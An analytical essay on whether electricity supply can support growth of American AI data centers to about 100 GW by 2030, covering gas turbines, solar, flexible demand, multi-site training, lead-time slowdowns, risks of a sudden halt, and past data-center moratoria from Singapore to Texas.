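Epoch expects high turbine production worldwide. GE Vernova plans to build 20 GW of turbines a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028. Siemens plans 22 GW a year until 2027 and over 30 GW by 2028. These plans add up to more than 200 GW by 2030, before counting Mitsubishi Heavy and smaller manufacturers.

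Most of these turbines will go outside the United States, so they may not be enough for 100 GW of data centers. American customers accounted for about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens' in the year before the essay. If those shares apply to the roughly 250 GW that the two companies would build from 2026 to 2030, about 70 GW will go to the United States. About 80% of that capacity counts toward meeting peak demand, which leaves just under 60 GW for all American customers, including data centers. Mitsubishi and other manufacturers would add to this.

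AI companies could get a bigger share of turbines by paying more. According to Epoch, data centers already make up 65% of Siemens' recent orders, though GE Vernova described them as only a small part of a backlog that ran into 2028. But outbidding other customers helps AI as a whole only while some of those customers are outside AI.

The supply of turbines will grow only if manufacturers expand, and they have room to do so. Epoch notes that manufacturers' planned spending on gas equipment through 2028 is several billion dollars, compared with the trillions that AI companies will need for computing hardware. Suppliers have begun to expand. Exame reports that the Brazilian company WEG is spending $165 million to make more generators in North America, but the first phase won't open until the second quarter of 2027. Expansion of this kind reduces the shortage over years, so it does little for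 sites that need power soon.

Estimates of the wait for gas turbines vary by turbine and by source. In December 2025, Epoch estimated 18 to 24 months from order to operation for small turbines, some of them based on jet engines, and 36 to 48 months for large plants. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years for the turbines alone, depending on the model. Their main scenario has a gas plant working after four years, which relies on the fastest delivery any manufacturer has reported. Epoch's estimate of "months but not years" may hold for developers that ordered early or can rent turbines, but it looks too optimistic for those ordering now.

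Small turbines are also expensive to run. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that electricity from a 10 to 20 MW plant in eastern Colorado costs 25 to 30 cents per kWh. Larger plants use less fuel per kWh, and their costs fall towards the price of grid power. If gas rises by $5 per million British thermal units, a small plant's electricity becomes about 6 cents per kWh more expensive. For 1 GW of such plants, that adds $0.5 billion a year, which is painful but still small compared with the cost of the chips. High gas prices might lead a developer to move to another state, but they are unlikely to make it shut down.

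Permits and pipelines are harder to get. Burning gas on site normally requires an air permit, and xAI ran turbines before it had received one. This saves time, but a regulator or court could order the turbines shut off. A gigawatt-scale site would also need its own large pipeline. In October 2025, Epoch knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation.

### Solar panels and batteries

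Solar power avoids waiting for turbines and paying for fuel. American developers installed about 40 GW in 2024, and Epoch assumes they keep up that pace for five years, adding 200 GW. Epoch divides this by five because panels produce nothing at night and little under cloud, leaving 40 GW to run data centers. By PJM's ratings for peak demand, the same panels would count for only 26 GW.

Installation, permits and grid connections hold solar back, not the supply of panels. American factories could make 55 GW of panels a year by mid-2025, and buyers can import more. A data center doesn't need a grid connection if it builds its own off-grid solar farm. A report that Epoch cites found room for over 1,000 GW of such systems in the Southwest, each with batteries and a little gas for backup, and estimated that a large one would take around two years to build.

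Nobody has tried to run data centers mainly on solar at anything like the scale AI would need, and as of December 2025, Epoch knew of no plan for a gigawatt-scale one. A gigawatt of solar panels covers about 30 square kilometres. If 1 GW of steady power takes 5 GW of panels, the site needs about 150 square kilometres, two and a half times the area of Manhattan. Newkirk and colleagues found that the price of land hardly affects the result, but they assumed that developers could buy it without delay or local opposition, which seems optimistic for a site of that size.

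Long cloudy spells affect the cost much more, because the batteries and panels must power the site through them. Newkirk and colleagues compared a dry location in Colorado with a foggy one in northern California that gets about as much sun over a year. Electricity cost 21 cents per kWh in Colorado and 61 cents in California, mostly because the California site's worst five days were much darker. Their DC system in West Texas costs 27 cents per kWh, or $2.4 billion a year for 1 GW at full load. A developer with capital costs of $7.9 billion a year could afford that, but it would be a significant expense.

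Some equipment for the DC design is not yet sold in quantity, and most electricians have trained on alternating current. Early builders will probably take longer than two years and save less than in the model.

### Using less power at the peak

A data center that can cut its power use for a few hours when demand on the grid peaks might not need a new power plant to get connected. According to Epoch, Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that existing American grids could supply about 76 GW of new load if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity use, and 126 GW if they gave up 1%.

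A quarter of a percent of a year's use equals 22 hours at full load. The cuts would mostly be partial and spread over about 85 hours, so a site would lower its use by roughly a quarter on average during those hours. This is a good deal for developers. A 1 GW site's capital cost is $7.9 billion a year, and 0.25% of that is about $20 million, less than the cost of one idle day. Most of the benefit comes from the first quarter of a percent, since going from 0.25% to 1% frees only another 50 GW.

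Operators can pause or move some AI work when power is short. Chips fail often enough during large training runs that developers already save their progress regularly and restart. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports advice to the US energy department that operators could send some customer requests to regions with spare power if the customers don't need instant answers. Google has agreed to flexible power arrangements in Indiana and Tennessee, and the start-up Emerald AI is working with Oracle and Nvidia on software for this flexibility.

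The large totals deserve some skepticism. Epoch itself worries that nobody knows what happens when grids rely on close to 100 GW of flexible demand. A national figure also doesn't show whether the power lines to a particular site have spare capacity. According to the same advice to the energy department, flexibility doesn't remove the need for firm power, meaning plants that can run whenever grid operators need them. And as more data centers use power outside peak hours, fewer hours with spare capacity remain.

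Rules are another obstacle. PJM once proposed making curtailment mandatory if too few customers volunteered. Data centers objected that they would get worse service than existing customers, and utilities said PJM had no authority to do it. But using existing capacity better does have political support. Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* quotes the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, calling for "more power out of our existing grid today".

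### Training one model at 23 sites

Even if the country has enough power in total, a developer may not find enough in one place. The largest training run could need 4 to 16 GW by 2030, and few places, if any, could power a new site of that size. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025) describes how to split a 10 GW run across 23 sites, each next to an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. The plants lie between Illinois, Philadelphia and Georgia, and 4,800 km of new optical fibre would connect the sites.

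Every site holds a full copy of the model. In each training step, a site processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, should change. The sites then exchange and combine these results and update their copies, so they all start the next step with the same model. This method, called data parallelism, is already common inside a single data center, and Nvidia has tested it between two sites 1,000 km apart.

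The sites must exchange results quickly. Epoch imagines training a model with 72 trillion parameters for 100 days, in about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. It allows 5% of each step, about a quarter of a second, for the exchange. Light takes only 24 milliseconds of that to travel through the fibre. Sending the results in the remaining 220 milliseconds or so would require a network that carries 6 petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. If the sites can do no useful work during the exchange, the run takes five days longer.

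Epoch estimates that the network would cost $410 million, of which $290 million is for laying fibre and the rest for switches. It puts the data centers and their servers at about $240 billion, so even if the network cost five times as much as estimated, it would add less than 1% to the total.

Developers would still prefer to train on one campus. Using more sites means more connections that can fail, more complicated software, and permits from many local authorities and for the fibre between sites. A future training method might also need more communication than the network can carry. Epoch AI expects companies to expand single sites as far as they can and to spread a run across several only when they can't reach the size they want otherwise. Microsoft, Google and others are preparing for this by building gigawatt-scale sites with links between them, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized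 training over the internet scale?* (2025).

Splitting a training run across sites doesn't add electricity. The spare gas plants in Epoch's design are mostly idle because the grid needs them only at peak demand. One of them, in Maryland, produces 2% of what it could in a year. A data center next door would have to cut its use during those peak hours, so much of this spare capacity is already part of Norris and colleagues' 76 GW. Because all the sites wait for each other at every step, one that slows down would hold up the rest unless the software moved its work elsewhere.

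### Do the substitutes add up to 100 GW?

| Source | New American supply by 2030 | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | Just under 60 GW for all users, plus Mitsubishi and others | 25–30 cents per kWh for small plants, near grid prices for large ones | Turbine backlog |
| Solar with batteries | 26–40 GW for all users | 27 cents per kWh in West Texas | Land and cloudy spells |
| Flexible demand | About 76 GW | Around $20 million a year per GW | Grid rules, and no experience at this scale |
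| Training at many sites | Nothing new | $410 million for a 10 GW network | Only makes existing supply usable |

The first three rows add up to 160 to 175 GW. AI in the United States probably had about 15 GW at the end of 2025, so it needs another 85 GW, about half of that total, to reach 100 GW by 2030. Other customers also want new gas and solar plants, but AI companies can outbid most of them. Epoch's conclusion is plausible on these numbers.

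Epoch's argument depends heavily on flexible demand. Without it, AI would need nearly all of the gas and solar capacity that the United States adds in five years, or turbine manufacturers would have to expand well beyond their current plans. Epoch also counts on next-generation geothermal plants, but expects them to contribute only hundreds of megawatts by 2028 and perhaps 40 gigawatts by 2035.

The essay makes no claim about the years after 2030, when demand would be harder to meet. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, starts from a forecast that American AI will need 50 GW in 2030. If growth continued at the same pace, it would need 500 GW by 2035, more electricity than all American customers buy today. Horton, who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, argues that AI companies would have to invest far more in energy now to have that power in time.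 Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, reports that Goldman Sachs is similarly pessimistic about the American grid. But the industry could fall far short of 500 GW and still grow. If it got 150 GW, it would have three times the power forecast for 2030.

Developers will generally use up the quickest power sources first. Once they have taken the spare grid capacity and the turbines available to rent, they will have to move on to slower or more expensive sources, and growth will slow. Sources run out at different times in different places, so the slowdown should be gradual unless something disrupts many of them at once.

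### How longer lead times slow growth

The mechanism can work even when developers eventually get everything they order. In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI argues that investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion of computing in one go, because they don't know whether it will earn its money back. They would rather pay for something like a tenfold expansion, wait until the resulting models are on sale, and then decide about the next. As the projects get bigger, that wait gets longer:

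| Investment in computing | What sets the pace | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center and its power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

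Epoch concludes that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time. When Epoch wrote this, OpenAI had computing worth more than $15 billion and was growing it by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that pace, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

Two tenfold increases add about five years, not two, because every round of investment has to wait. If one round is growth by a factor of 2.2, which used to take a year, OpenAI needs a little over five rounds to reach a trillion dollars. Each round adds about four months to the lead time, so the first takes four months longer than before, the second eight, and the fifth twenty. These delays total about five years. Growth slows from 120% a year to about 80% in the first round and 34% in the fifth, without stopping.

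*Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument about single training runs. If the infrastructure for a tenfold increase in chips takes four years to build, the number of chips can grow by a factor of only about 1.8 a year. But the estimate assumes that nobody can train efficiently across many sites, which Epoch's 23-site design gives good reason to doubt.

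Epoch has doubts about its own model too. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, when a project of that size normally takes up to two years, so a determined company can beat the usual lead times. A government could do the same with an emergency programme, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Investors might also learn to predict returns from tests of new models instead of waiting for sales. Epoch is also unsure of the size of the effect. Elsewhere in the essay, it gives eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and considers four months plausible. In the simple calculation above, eight months would put the trillion-dollar cluster in about 2034, and four months in about 2032.

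Power is only part of this model. At $300 billion, the new chip factory has the longest lead time, and investors' caution matters at every stage. Power may matter more than Epoch assumed, because the essay allows two to three years for a large power plant and the turbines alone can now take longer. The slowdown also applies to a company's total computing, so Epoch thinks developers could keep making their training runs five times larger each year for another year or two by giving those runs a larger share of the chips.

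OpenAI's Stargate project will be an early test of the slowdown that Epoch AI's lead-time model predicts. Epoch's *AI energy use* lists 0.3 GW in operation at Abilene in April 2026 and more than 9 GW planned across all the American sites by 2029. Capacity has to grow about 2.5-fold each year to meet that plan, so the project would miss its target if it slowed in the way the model predicts.

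## What could cut off AI's power suddenly?

The argument for a gradual slowdown relies on power sources running out at different times in different places. A sudden halt would need something that affects most of the industry within months. Several news stories in 2026 said that power shortages could cause such a halt by 2030. They relied on forecasts from the research firm Gartner in June and the insurance broker Howden in November. Neither firm predicts a halt, but Howden's figures are useful for working out what a halt would take.

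### What Gartner and Howden predict

Gartner (2026) expects the power demand of the world's data centers to rise from 104 GW in 2025 to 132 GW in 2026 and 290 GW in 2030. It expects their electricity use to pass 1,200 TWh by 2030, whereas seven months earlier it forecast 980 TWh for that year (Gartner, 2025). In the June release, Gartner also warns that the grid will not be able to supply all the data centers companies want to build, and advises companies to secure grid access and use electricity more efficiently. It gives no date when construction would stop, and its forecast that power demand will grow by about 22% a year until 2030 could hardly come true if construction stopped before then.

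The prediction of a halt seems to have come from the press. TechRadar's *Could data center growth halt by 2030?* reported that power limits could bring expansion to "a grinding halt by 2030 if not addressed". In November, TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* then credited Gartner with the warning that construction could halt by 2030. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives a lower forecast than Gartner's, but still shows data centers' electricity use doubling to 950 TWh in 2030.

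*A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports Howden's finding that power to American data centers has grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2%. Data centers used 0.1% of grid capacity in 2000 and about 5% in 2025. To stay at 5% through 2030, they would need to get as much as 58% of their power, roughly 110 GW, from outside the grid.

Howden itself thinks that unlikely. According to ServerNews' *Энергопотребление ЦОД в США растёт в 10 раз быстрее, чем мощности электросетей*, Howden expects data centers to depend more on the shared grid, construction to slow down in areas short of power, and the use of other power sources to grow. Howden is therefore forecasting a gradual slowdown in some regions. Construction could still take up to 72 months longer, according to Lisay (2026) in *Data center power demand is outpacing the grid tenfold*.

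TechRadar's November article also says that demand from data centers "outstrips supply by ten times", and Computertrends' *Datová centra spotřebovávají elektřinu rychleji, než ji USA dokážou vyrábět* makes a similar claim. Both articles confuse growth rates with amounts. Data center demand grew almost ten times as fast as the grid, but that demand was only 5% of the grid's capacity.

### When would data centers take all of the grid's growth?

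Suppose the grid has a capacity of 100 in 2025 and data centers take 5. In the next year the grid grows by 2, and data centers grow by 19% of 5, or 0.95. They therefore take about half of the new capacity. They take all of it when their share of the grid, $s$, is large enough that

$$0.19 \times s = 0.02, \quad \text{so} \quad s \approx 10.5\%$$

If both growth rates hold, data centers reach that share in a little under five years, around 2030:

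$$5\% \times \left(\frac{1.19}{1.02}\right)^{4.8} \approx 10.5\%$$

The 5% looks about right. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) puts the grid power supplied to American data centers at 64.4 GW in 2025, which is 4.9% of the 1,318 GW that CSIS gives for all US power plants. (This is not a fully independent check, because Howden used S&P data too.)

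The growth rates are less certain. S&P found that data center demand grew by 25% in 2025, and its forecast of 152 GW by 2030, in a June post by S&P Global (2026), implies 21 to 27% a year, depending on when in 2030 the industry gets there. Yet an April report by S&P Global (2026) gives about 19% for AI data centers alone. Howden's own 58% requires slightly faster growth than its historical average, since 19% a year would give 54%. As for the grid, CSIS's figures imply that capacity has grown by only about 1% a year since 2010. The date moves a lot with these assumptions:

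| Data center growth per year | Grid growth per year | Part of grid growth taken at a 5% share | Share at which they take all of it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 2% | 48% | 10.5% | Around 2030 |
| 25% | 2% | 63% | 8% | Around 2028 |
| 19% | 1% | 95% | 5.3% | 2026 |
| 19% | 3% | 32% | 15.8% | Around 2033 |

Data centers would keep growing after they reached the limit set by the grid's growth, but gradually more slowly. If they took all of that growth from 2030 and everyone else's demand stayed flat, as American demand nearly did for about 25 years, they would still grow by 19% in the first year, then by 16%, 14% and 13%. If other customers' demand grew by 1% a year instead, data centers would already be running into the limit in 2026, but their growth would slow in much the same way.

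For growth to stop, the grid would have to be unable to expand faster, and other customers would have to use the whole 2% themselves and have first claim on it. Higher prices normally prevent this by encouraging companies to build plants and other customers to use less. But politicians may hold prices down because households vote. Arshad cites a study by Feng and You at Cornell University that found data centers raised wholesale prices by nearly 20% in the southern Bay Area in 2025 and paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs of their growth in four grids. In ITPro's *Data center industry faces ticking power time bomb*, Chris Seiple of Wood Mackenzie says that prices high enough to pay for new plants would cause a political outcry. If politicians hold prices down, new supply will come more slowly and other customers will have little reason to use less.

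Even then, the shortage would build up over years. A sudden halt needs a trigger, and the four main candidates are a grid operator running out of spare capacity, data centers disconnecting all at once, an interruption of fuel or equipment supplies, and lenders no longer financing construction. The first and third can each happen in two ways. The durations below are rough guesses because most of these events have not yet affected AI on a large scale.

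| Event | Possible trigger | What it stops | Reach | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator refuses new customers | Too little reserve capacity | New sites | One grid region | Years |
| Grid operator disconnects large customers | Extreme heat or cold | Running sites | One region, or several with the same weather | Hours to days |
| Many sites drop off the grid at once | Fault on a power line | Running sites, if it causes a blackout | One connected grid | Hours to days |
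| Fuel stops arriving | Pipeline failure | Running sites with gas plants | Sites on the same pipelines | Days to weeks |
| Equipment stops arriving | Loss of a factory, export ban | New sites | Worldwide | Months to years |
| Lenders withdraw | Default by a large borrower | New sites | Worldwide | Months to years |

### A grid operator runs out of spare capacity

Grid operators keep more capacity than they expect to need, because plants break down and the weather can be worse than forecast. PJM buys this reserve in auctions. In its December 2025 auction, for the year starting in June 2027, it fell about 6.6 GW short of its reliability requirement, with a reserve of 14.8% above expected peak demand against a target of about 20%. That is enough for an ordinary summer, but it makes a shortage more likely when a heat wave coincides with plant failures. The new resources in the July 2026 auction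 would cover less than a tenth of that shortfall.

Forecasts for the rest of the decade don't settle how bad this will get. Wood Mackenzie finds that PJM has 78 GW of committed data center demand but only 36 GW of power plants in its pipeline, based on PJM's ratings of what plants can supply at peak demand. But utilities often commit to serve more data centers than developers will build. McKinsey's *Powering AI* found that nationwide, even contracted and high-confidence projects add up to about twice the demand expected in 2030. If the same is true in PJM, data centers will need about 39 GW, slightly more than the pipeline would supply.

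BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects PJM to have 31 GW of data centers by 2030. ITPro's *US data center power demand forecast to hit 106GW by 2035* compares this with 28.7 GW of new power plants and concludes that there is almost no buffer. That comparison is too pessimistic in one way, because the 31 GW includes data centers that already have power, but some of the new plants will only replace old ones that close.

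Texas may also run short of power. ERCOT has forecast a possible shortfall for the summer of 2028, but the forecast includes many unbuilt data centers. The audit of about 300 proposals, due in December 2026, should show how many are real. Texas has also started to study large customers in batches, though BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds no evidence so far that this helps.

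A grid operator short of capacity can refuse new customers for years, because new gas turbines take five to seven years to arrive, but sites already running keep their power. The operator has little reason to refuse everyone, since it can connect a new site on the condition that the site uses less power when demand peaks. In ECD Online's *Is data centre development outpacing the grid?*, Seiple calls such connections "a stopgap, not a long-term solution", but they let a site open while it waits for full service.

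The operator can also disconnect running sites in an emergency. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, requires customers of 75 MW or more that connect after the end of that year to have equipment that lets the grid operator or utility cut them off when it has to shed load. PJM has less power to single out data centers because FERC rejected most of its plan for curtailing them. In a severe shortage, utilities there would probably also cut off neighbourhoods in rotation.

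Temporarily disconnecting data centers would reduce AI computing far less than refusing to connect them. A site that loses power for 50 hours in a year loses 0.6% of its computing time, and less if it has backup generators. Developers of large AI training runs save their progress regularly, so S&P Global seems mostly wrong about these runs when it reports that training runs cannot easily save their progress and often have to restart from the beginning after an interruption. Serving customers is harder to interrupt. Ember's *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention* (2026) estimates that only 3% of the world's data center capacity could shift its power demand, and reports more potential in on-site generation and batteries.

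If PJM alone refused new data centers, developers would go elsewhere. If Texas closed at the same time, they would lose the most obvious alternative. Texas and Virginia together have roughly a third of American data center capacity, and PJM covers several other large markets. Refusals would spread further if other regions were waiting for the same turbines and transformers. According to Tom's Hardware, planned projects in many parts of the world would already need more power than the local system's current peak load. Emergency disconnections spread when a heat wave covers several neighbouring grids, which usually help each other with spare power but then have none to share. The heat wave ends within days or weeks.

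### Many data centers switch off at once

A grid can also fail because data centers suddenly use much less power. Supply and demand have to stay in balance from second to second. If a lot of demand disappears, generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises. If it rises too far, power plants disconnect to protect themselves, and the resulting shortage can black out a whole region.

A milder version of this happened in Northern Virginia on 10 July 2024. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, describes it in an incident review. A fault on a high-voltage line caused six brief voltage disturbances in 82 seconds. Many data centers have backup systems that count such disturbances and switch the site to its own power after three within a minute. About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid almost at once, and staff had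 to reconnect sites by hand.

The Eastern grid is large enough that its frequency rose only slightly, though operators had to bring the voltage back down. The data centers were on backup power, so the event was much more of a problem for the grid than for their customers. ERCOT's engineers have estimated that Texas's smaller grid can safely lose about 2.6 GW of demand at once. Two campuses the size of Stargate's in Abilene would draw almost that much.

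In September 2025 NERC issued an alert recommending better testing and modelling of large customers before they connect. The recommendations are not binding, and NERC's standards have traditionally applied to power companies rather than their customers. ERCOT has been working on rules that would require large electronic loads to stay connected through short disturbances. Owners can often achieve this just by changing the settings of their backup systems, although some older sites may need new equipment.

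The United States has three main grids, in the East, the West and Texas. They do not share a frequency, so a blackout in one would not directly cause a blackout in another. Most sites would be back online within hours or days, but the regulatory response is a greater danger to AI. If data centers caused a blackout that affected millions of people, regulators could stop connecting new ones until owners proved that it wouldn't happen again. Data centers across the country use similar backup systems, so regulators in other regions might do the same. A one-day blackout could then delay new sites for months, and perhaps longer where owners had to replace equipment.

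### Fuel or equipment stops arriving

Gas plants need a continuous supply of gas because most store little or no fuel. When a pipeline fails or gas wells freeze, a data center with its own gas plant and no grid connection can run on diesel until its tanks are empty. A data center connected to the grid is safer, unless the same gas shortage has shut down the power plants that supply the grid.

AI will probably depend more on this kind of supply. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that on-site generation will power well over half of new American data centers from 2028. TechRadar reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines. Data centers with their own gas turbines rely less on the utility but more on a gas pipeline.

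A pipeline failure affects only the sites and power plants that the pipeline supplies. A war that closes a major gas shipping route, as happened with the Strait of Hormuz, affects many more places. But in a country like the United States, which produces its own gas, it mainly raises prices, and AI companies can afford to pay more. Countries that import most of their gas are in more danger, since they may be unable to buy enough and have to ration it. Most of the industry would therefore lose power suddenly only if several large pipelines failed at once, or if a government gave heating and hospitals priority over data centers during a long shortage.

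Equipment shortages can spread more easily because developers everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers. According to Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*, gas engine makers are under much the same pressure as turbine makers. Tom's Hardware reports that even the jet engines some AI companies use for power are in short supply, particularly their turbine blades. If a major factory burned down or a government banned exports, buyers would have few other suppliers.

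Losing one manufacturer of turbines or transformers would not stop AI's growth immediately, because sites that are about to open already have theirs. The missing deliveries would affect sites planned for one to several years later, which would give other manufacturers time to produce more. Ontiveros and colleagues write that overcoming the limited capacity of GE Vernova and Siemens "proved far easier than many had feared", because companies such as Bloom Energy and Wärtsilä supplied alternatives. The loss would be expensive, but it would probably slow construction without halting it. A design fault that forced owners to shut down every turbine of a common model would be more sudden and could also affect running sites.

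### Chips without power earn nothing

Lenders' reaction to a local power shortage could stop AI's power supply from growing around the world within weeks. Suppose a data center company borrows to buy chips, and they arrive a year before its grid connection. The company has to pay interest while the chips lose value and earn nothing. If it misses a payment, its lenders may check their other data center loans and find more chips without power. They would then charge more for new loans or stop lending, and developers would cancel orders, even for sites that could have had electricity.

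The IEA considers data center growth sensitive to market sentiment and borrowing terms. But the insurer Allianz Commercial (2026) wrote in August that the main constraints are power, permitting and land, "not financing". Both can be right, because lenders may have plenty of money for data centers until a few large loans go bad.

The damage from idle chips depends on how many there are. Kathryn Burke of Marsh expects 50 to 60% of data center projects to miss the one-to-two-year timelines developers are counting on, though Ontiveros and colleagues say headlines about delays are often overblown. A late project doesn't necessarily leave chips idle, since the owner can order them later, sell them or move them to another site.

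If the industry installed 30 GW of AI hardware in a year and a tenth of it had to wait a year for power, the delay would cost about $24 billion at Bernstein's depreciation figure of $7.9 billion per GW. Citigroup expects the large technology companies alone to spend more than $2.8 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2029, or roughly $700 billion a year. The loss would be about 3% of that annual spending, or about 11% if a third of the hardware were idle. The largest companies could probably absorb even the higher loss, but a smaller company with one delayed campus and a lot of debt could not.

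Howden estimates much lower losses. It expects delays of two to six years to cost the largest projects $0.8 billion to $2.4 billion in revenue, or about $400 million a year. This may be closer to what a developer loses on an empty building than to what an AI company loses on idle chips. Howden also warns of gaps in insurance coverage, according to Lisay. If insurers don't pay for delays in getting power, more of the loss falls on owners and their lenders.

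Data centers that are already running would mostly survive a credit crisis. Chips cost far more to buy than to run, so a lender that takes over a bankrupt company's data center earns more by renting it out, even at a much lower rent, than by switching it off. Cancelled projects would also free up turbines and grid connections for companies that still had money. The halt in investment would last longer if customers were also buying less AI, because cheap power would not bring investors back.

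The most plausible route to a sudden halt combines several of these events in 2028. TechRadar reports that chip and memory shortages should ease in late 2027 or early 2028, so more hardware would arrive just as PJM enters its year of low reserves and Texas approaches the summer for which ERCOT forecast a shortfall. If both grids refused new customers, or regulators blocked new customers after a blackout, some borrowers would be left with chips they couldn't use, and their defaults could frighten lenders in other countries. That last step is the least certain to stop the industry, because the largest AI companies can pay for much of their construction from their own profits. New power would stop across most of the industry only if those companies also lost confidence in AI's returns.

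## What happened when power limits were reached before?

Governments and grid operators have already stopped new data centers in several places, most recently in Texas, and in early 2026 a war cut off a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas. These events give some idea of how much a power limit reduces growth, and for how long. Computer processors also reached a power limit about twenty years ago, which ended one kind of progress within a few years.

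### Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin

In 2019 Singapore's government stopped releasing state land for data centers and paused new ones on state land that companies already held. Existing sites kept running. Data centers used about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020. The government lifted the pause in January 2022 but made developers compete for small amounts of capacity. It didn't choose the first four winners, who got about 80 MW in total, until July 2023. In 2024, when Singapore had over 1.4 GW of data centers, the government offered at least 300 MW more.

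Much of the growth went to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. DC Byte, a firm that tracks data center markets, counted about 10 MW there in 2021 and more than 1.3 GW in 2024, most of it planned or under construction. Including those unfinished projects, Johor had nearly caught up with Singapore in three years. The pause can't explain all of this growth, because Johor has cheaper land and the AI boom began in those same years. But the pause probably reduced the region's total capacity very little.

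Companies that needed to be in Singapore itself lost the most. In 2023 the property firm CBRE found that less than 2% of the city's data center space was vacant and that rents were among the highest in the world. Johor also limited growth. By late 2024 a new state committee there had turned down about 30% of data center applications, partly because of concerns over water and power.

Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer paused new data centers in July 2019. About a year later they lifted the pause, but restricted data centers to certain areas and capped their total power. In 2022 the Dutch government banned new very large data centers in most of the country, exempting two northern municipalities that already had some. Meta gave up a planned campus in Zeewolde that year. In late 2023 Amsterdam said it would accept no new data centers beyond those already approved. The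 ten-year wait that Song and colleagues report for Amsterdam suggests that none of these limits solved the power shortage.

Around Dublin, new applicants for grid connections faced a sudden stop, but electricity use by Ireland's data centers kept growing, though more slowly each year. Ireland's energy regulator tightened its rules in November 2021, and EirGrid, the national grid operator, then expected to connect no new data centers in the area until 2028. Companies that already had contracts could still build and fill their sites. According to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, data centers used 31% more electricity in 2022 than the year before, 20% more in 2023 and 10% more in 2024, a total increase of more than 70% over those three years.

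Data centers' share of Irish electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, according to Marciniak's *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The regulator expects that existing contracts alone could raise the share to 31% by 2034. In December 2025, it replaced the halt on new data centers with conditions. Developers can build again if they provide enough generation or storage to match the most power they could draw from the grid, and also add renewable supply.

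When grid capacity ran short in West London, data centers that had applied early kept their power while other customers faced delays. Data centers had secured much of the spare capacity under a first-come, first-served rule. Marciniak reports that, from 2022, some housing developers learned they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. Population growth and electrification also contributed to the shortage.

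### Texas stops new connections

Texas matters more to AI than any of these cities. A quarter of the AI infrastructure planned for the United States is due to be built there, according to a CNN estimate cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026).

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection to the main Texas grid. No project could move forward until the audit was complete, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The same day, ERCOT paused Batch Zero, its first group study of large new customers, and stopped letting new data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more switch on.

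The pause did not stop every project, and data centers already in operation kept running. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) notes that the order may not cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's territory, or sites that run entirely on their own power plants. Sites between 25 and 75 MW only had to answer a survey about their effects on the community, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*.

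ERCOT also tried to protect projects that were nearly ready. Six were due to switch on in the first quarter of 2027 and up to 17 in the second. ERCOT asked for permission to include them in a required stability study during the audit, so the delay wouldn't automatically make them miss their dates. Mondaq points out that this wouldn't help a project that had already finished the study and planned to open sooner.

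A second pause began on 21 September, when Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centers, and ended by 16 November. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project* (Kern, 2026) reports that the first permit afterwards apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX project. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had resumed connections, though many people took the return of permits to mean that Texas had lifted its whole freeze. A developer with a permit could start building but might still have no grid power.

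By 3 December the grid pause had lasted four months. ERCOT had answers from 95% of the audited projects and planned to finish the audit by 10 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The state's utility commission was due to discuss the results a week later.

The audit has mostly removed projects that were unlikely to open soon. Before it began, customers had asked ERCOT for 474 GW, about five times the grid's record peak demand. In September ERCOT provisionally sorted the Batch Zero applicants:

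| ERCOT's decision | Projects | GW |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 204 | 66.4 |
| Second tier, for further study | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 |

The top tier alone equals almost three quarters of Texas's record peak demand. Even after ERCOT excluded most of the requested gigawatts, the state would struggle to supply the rest.

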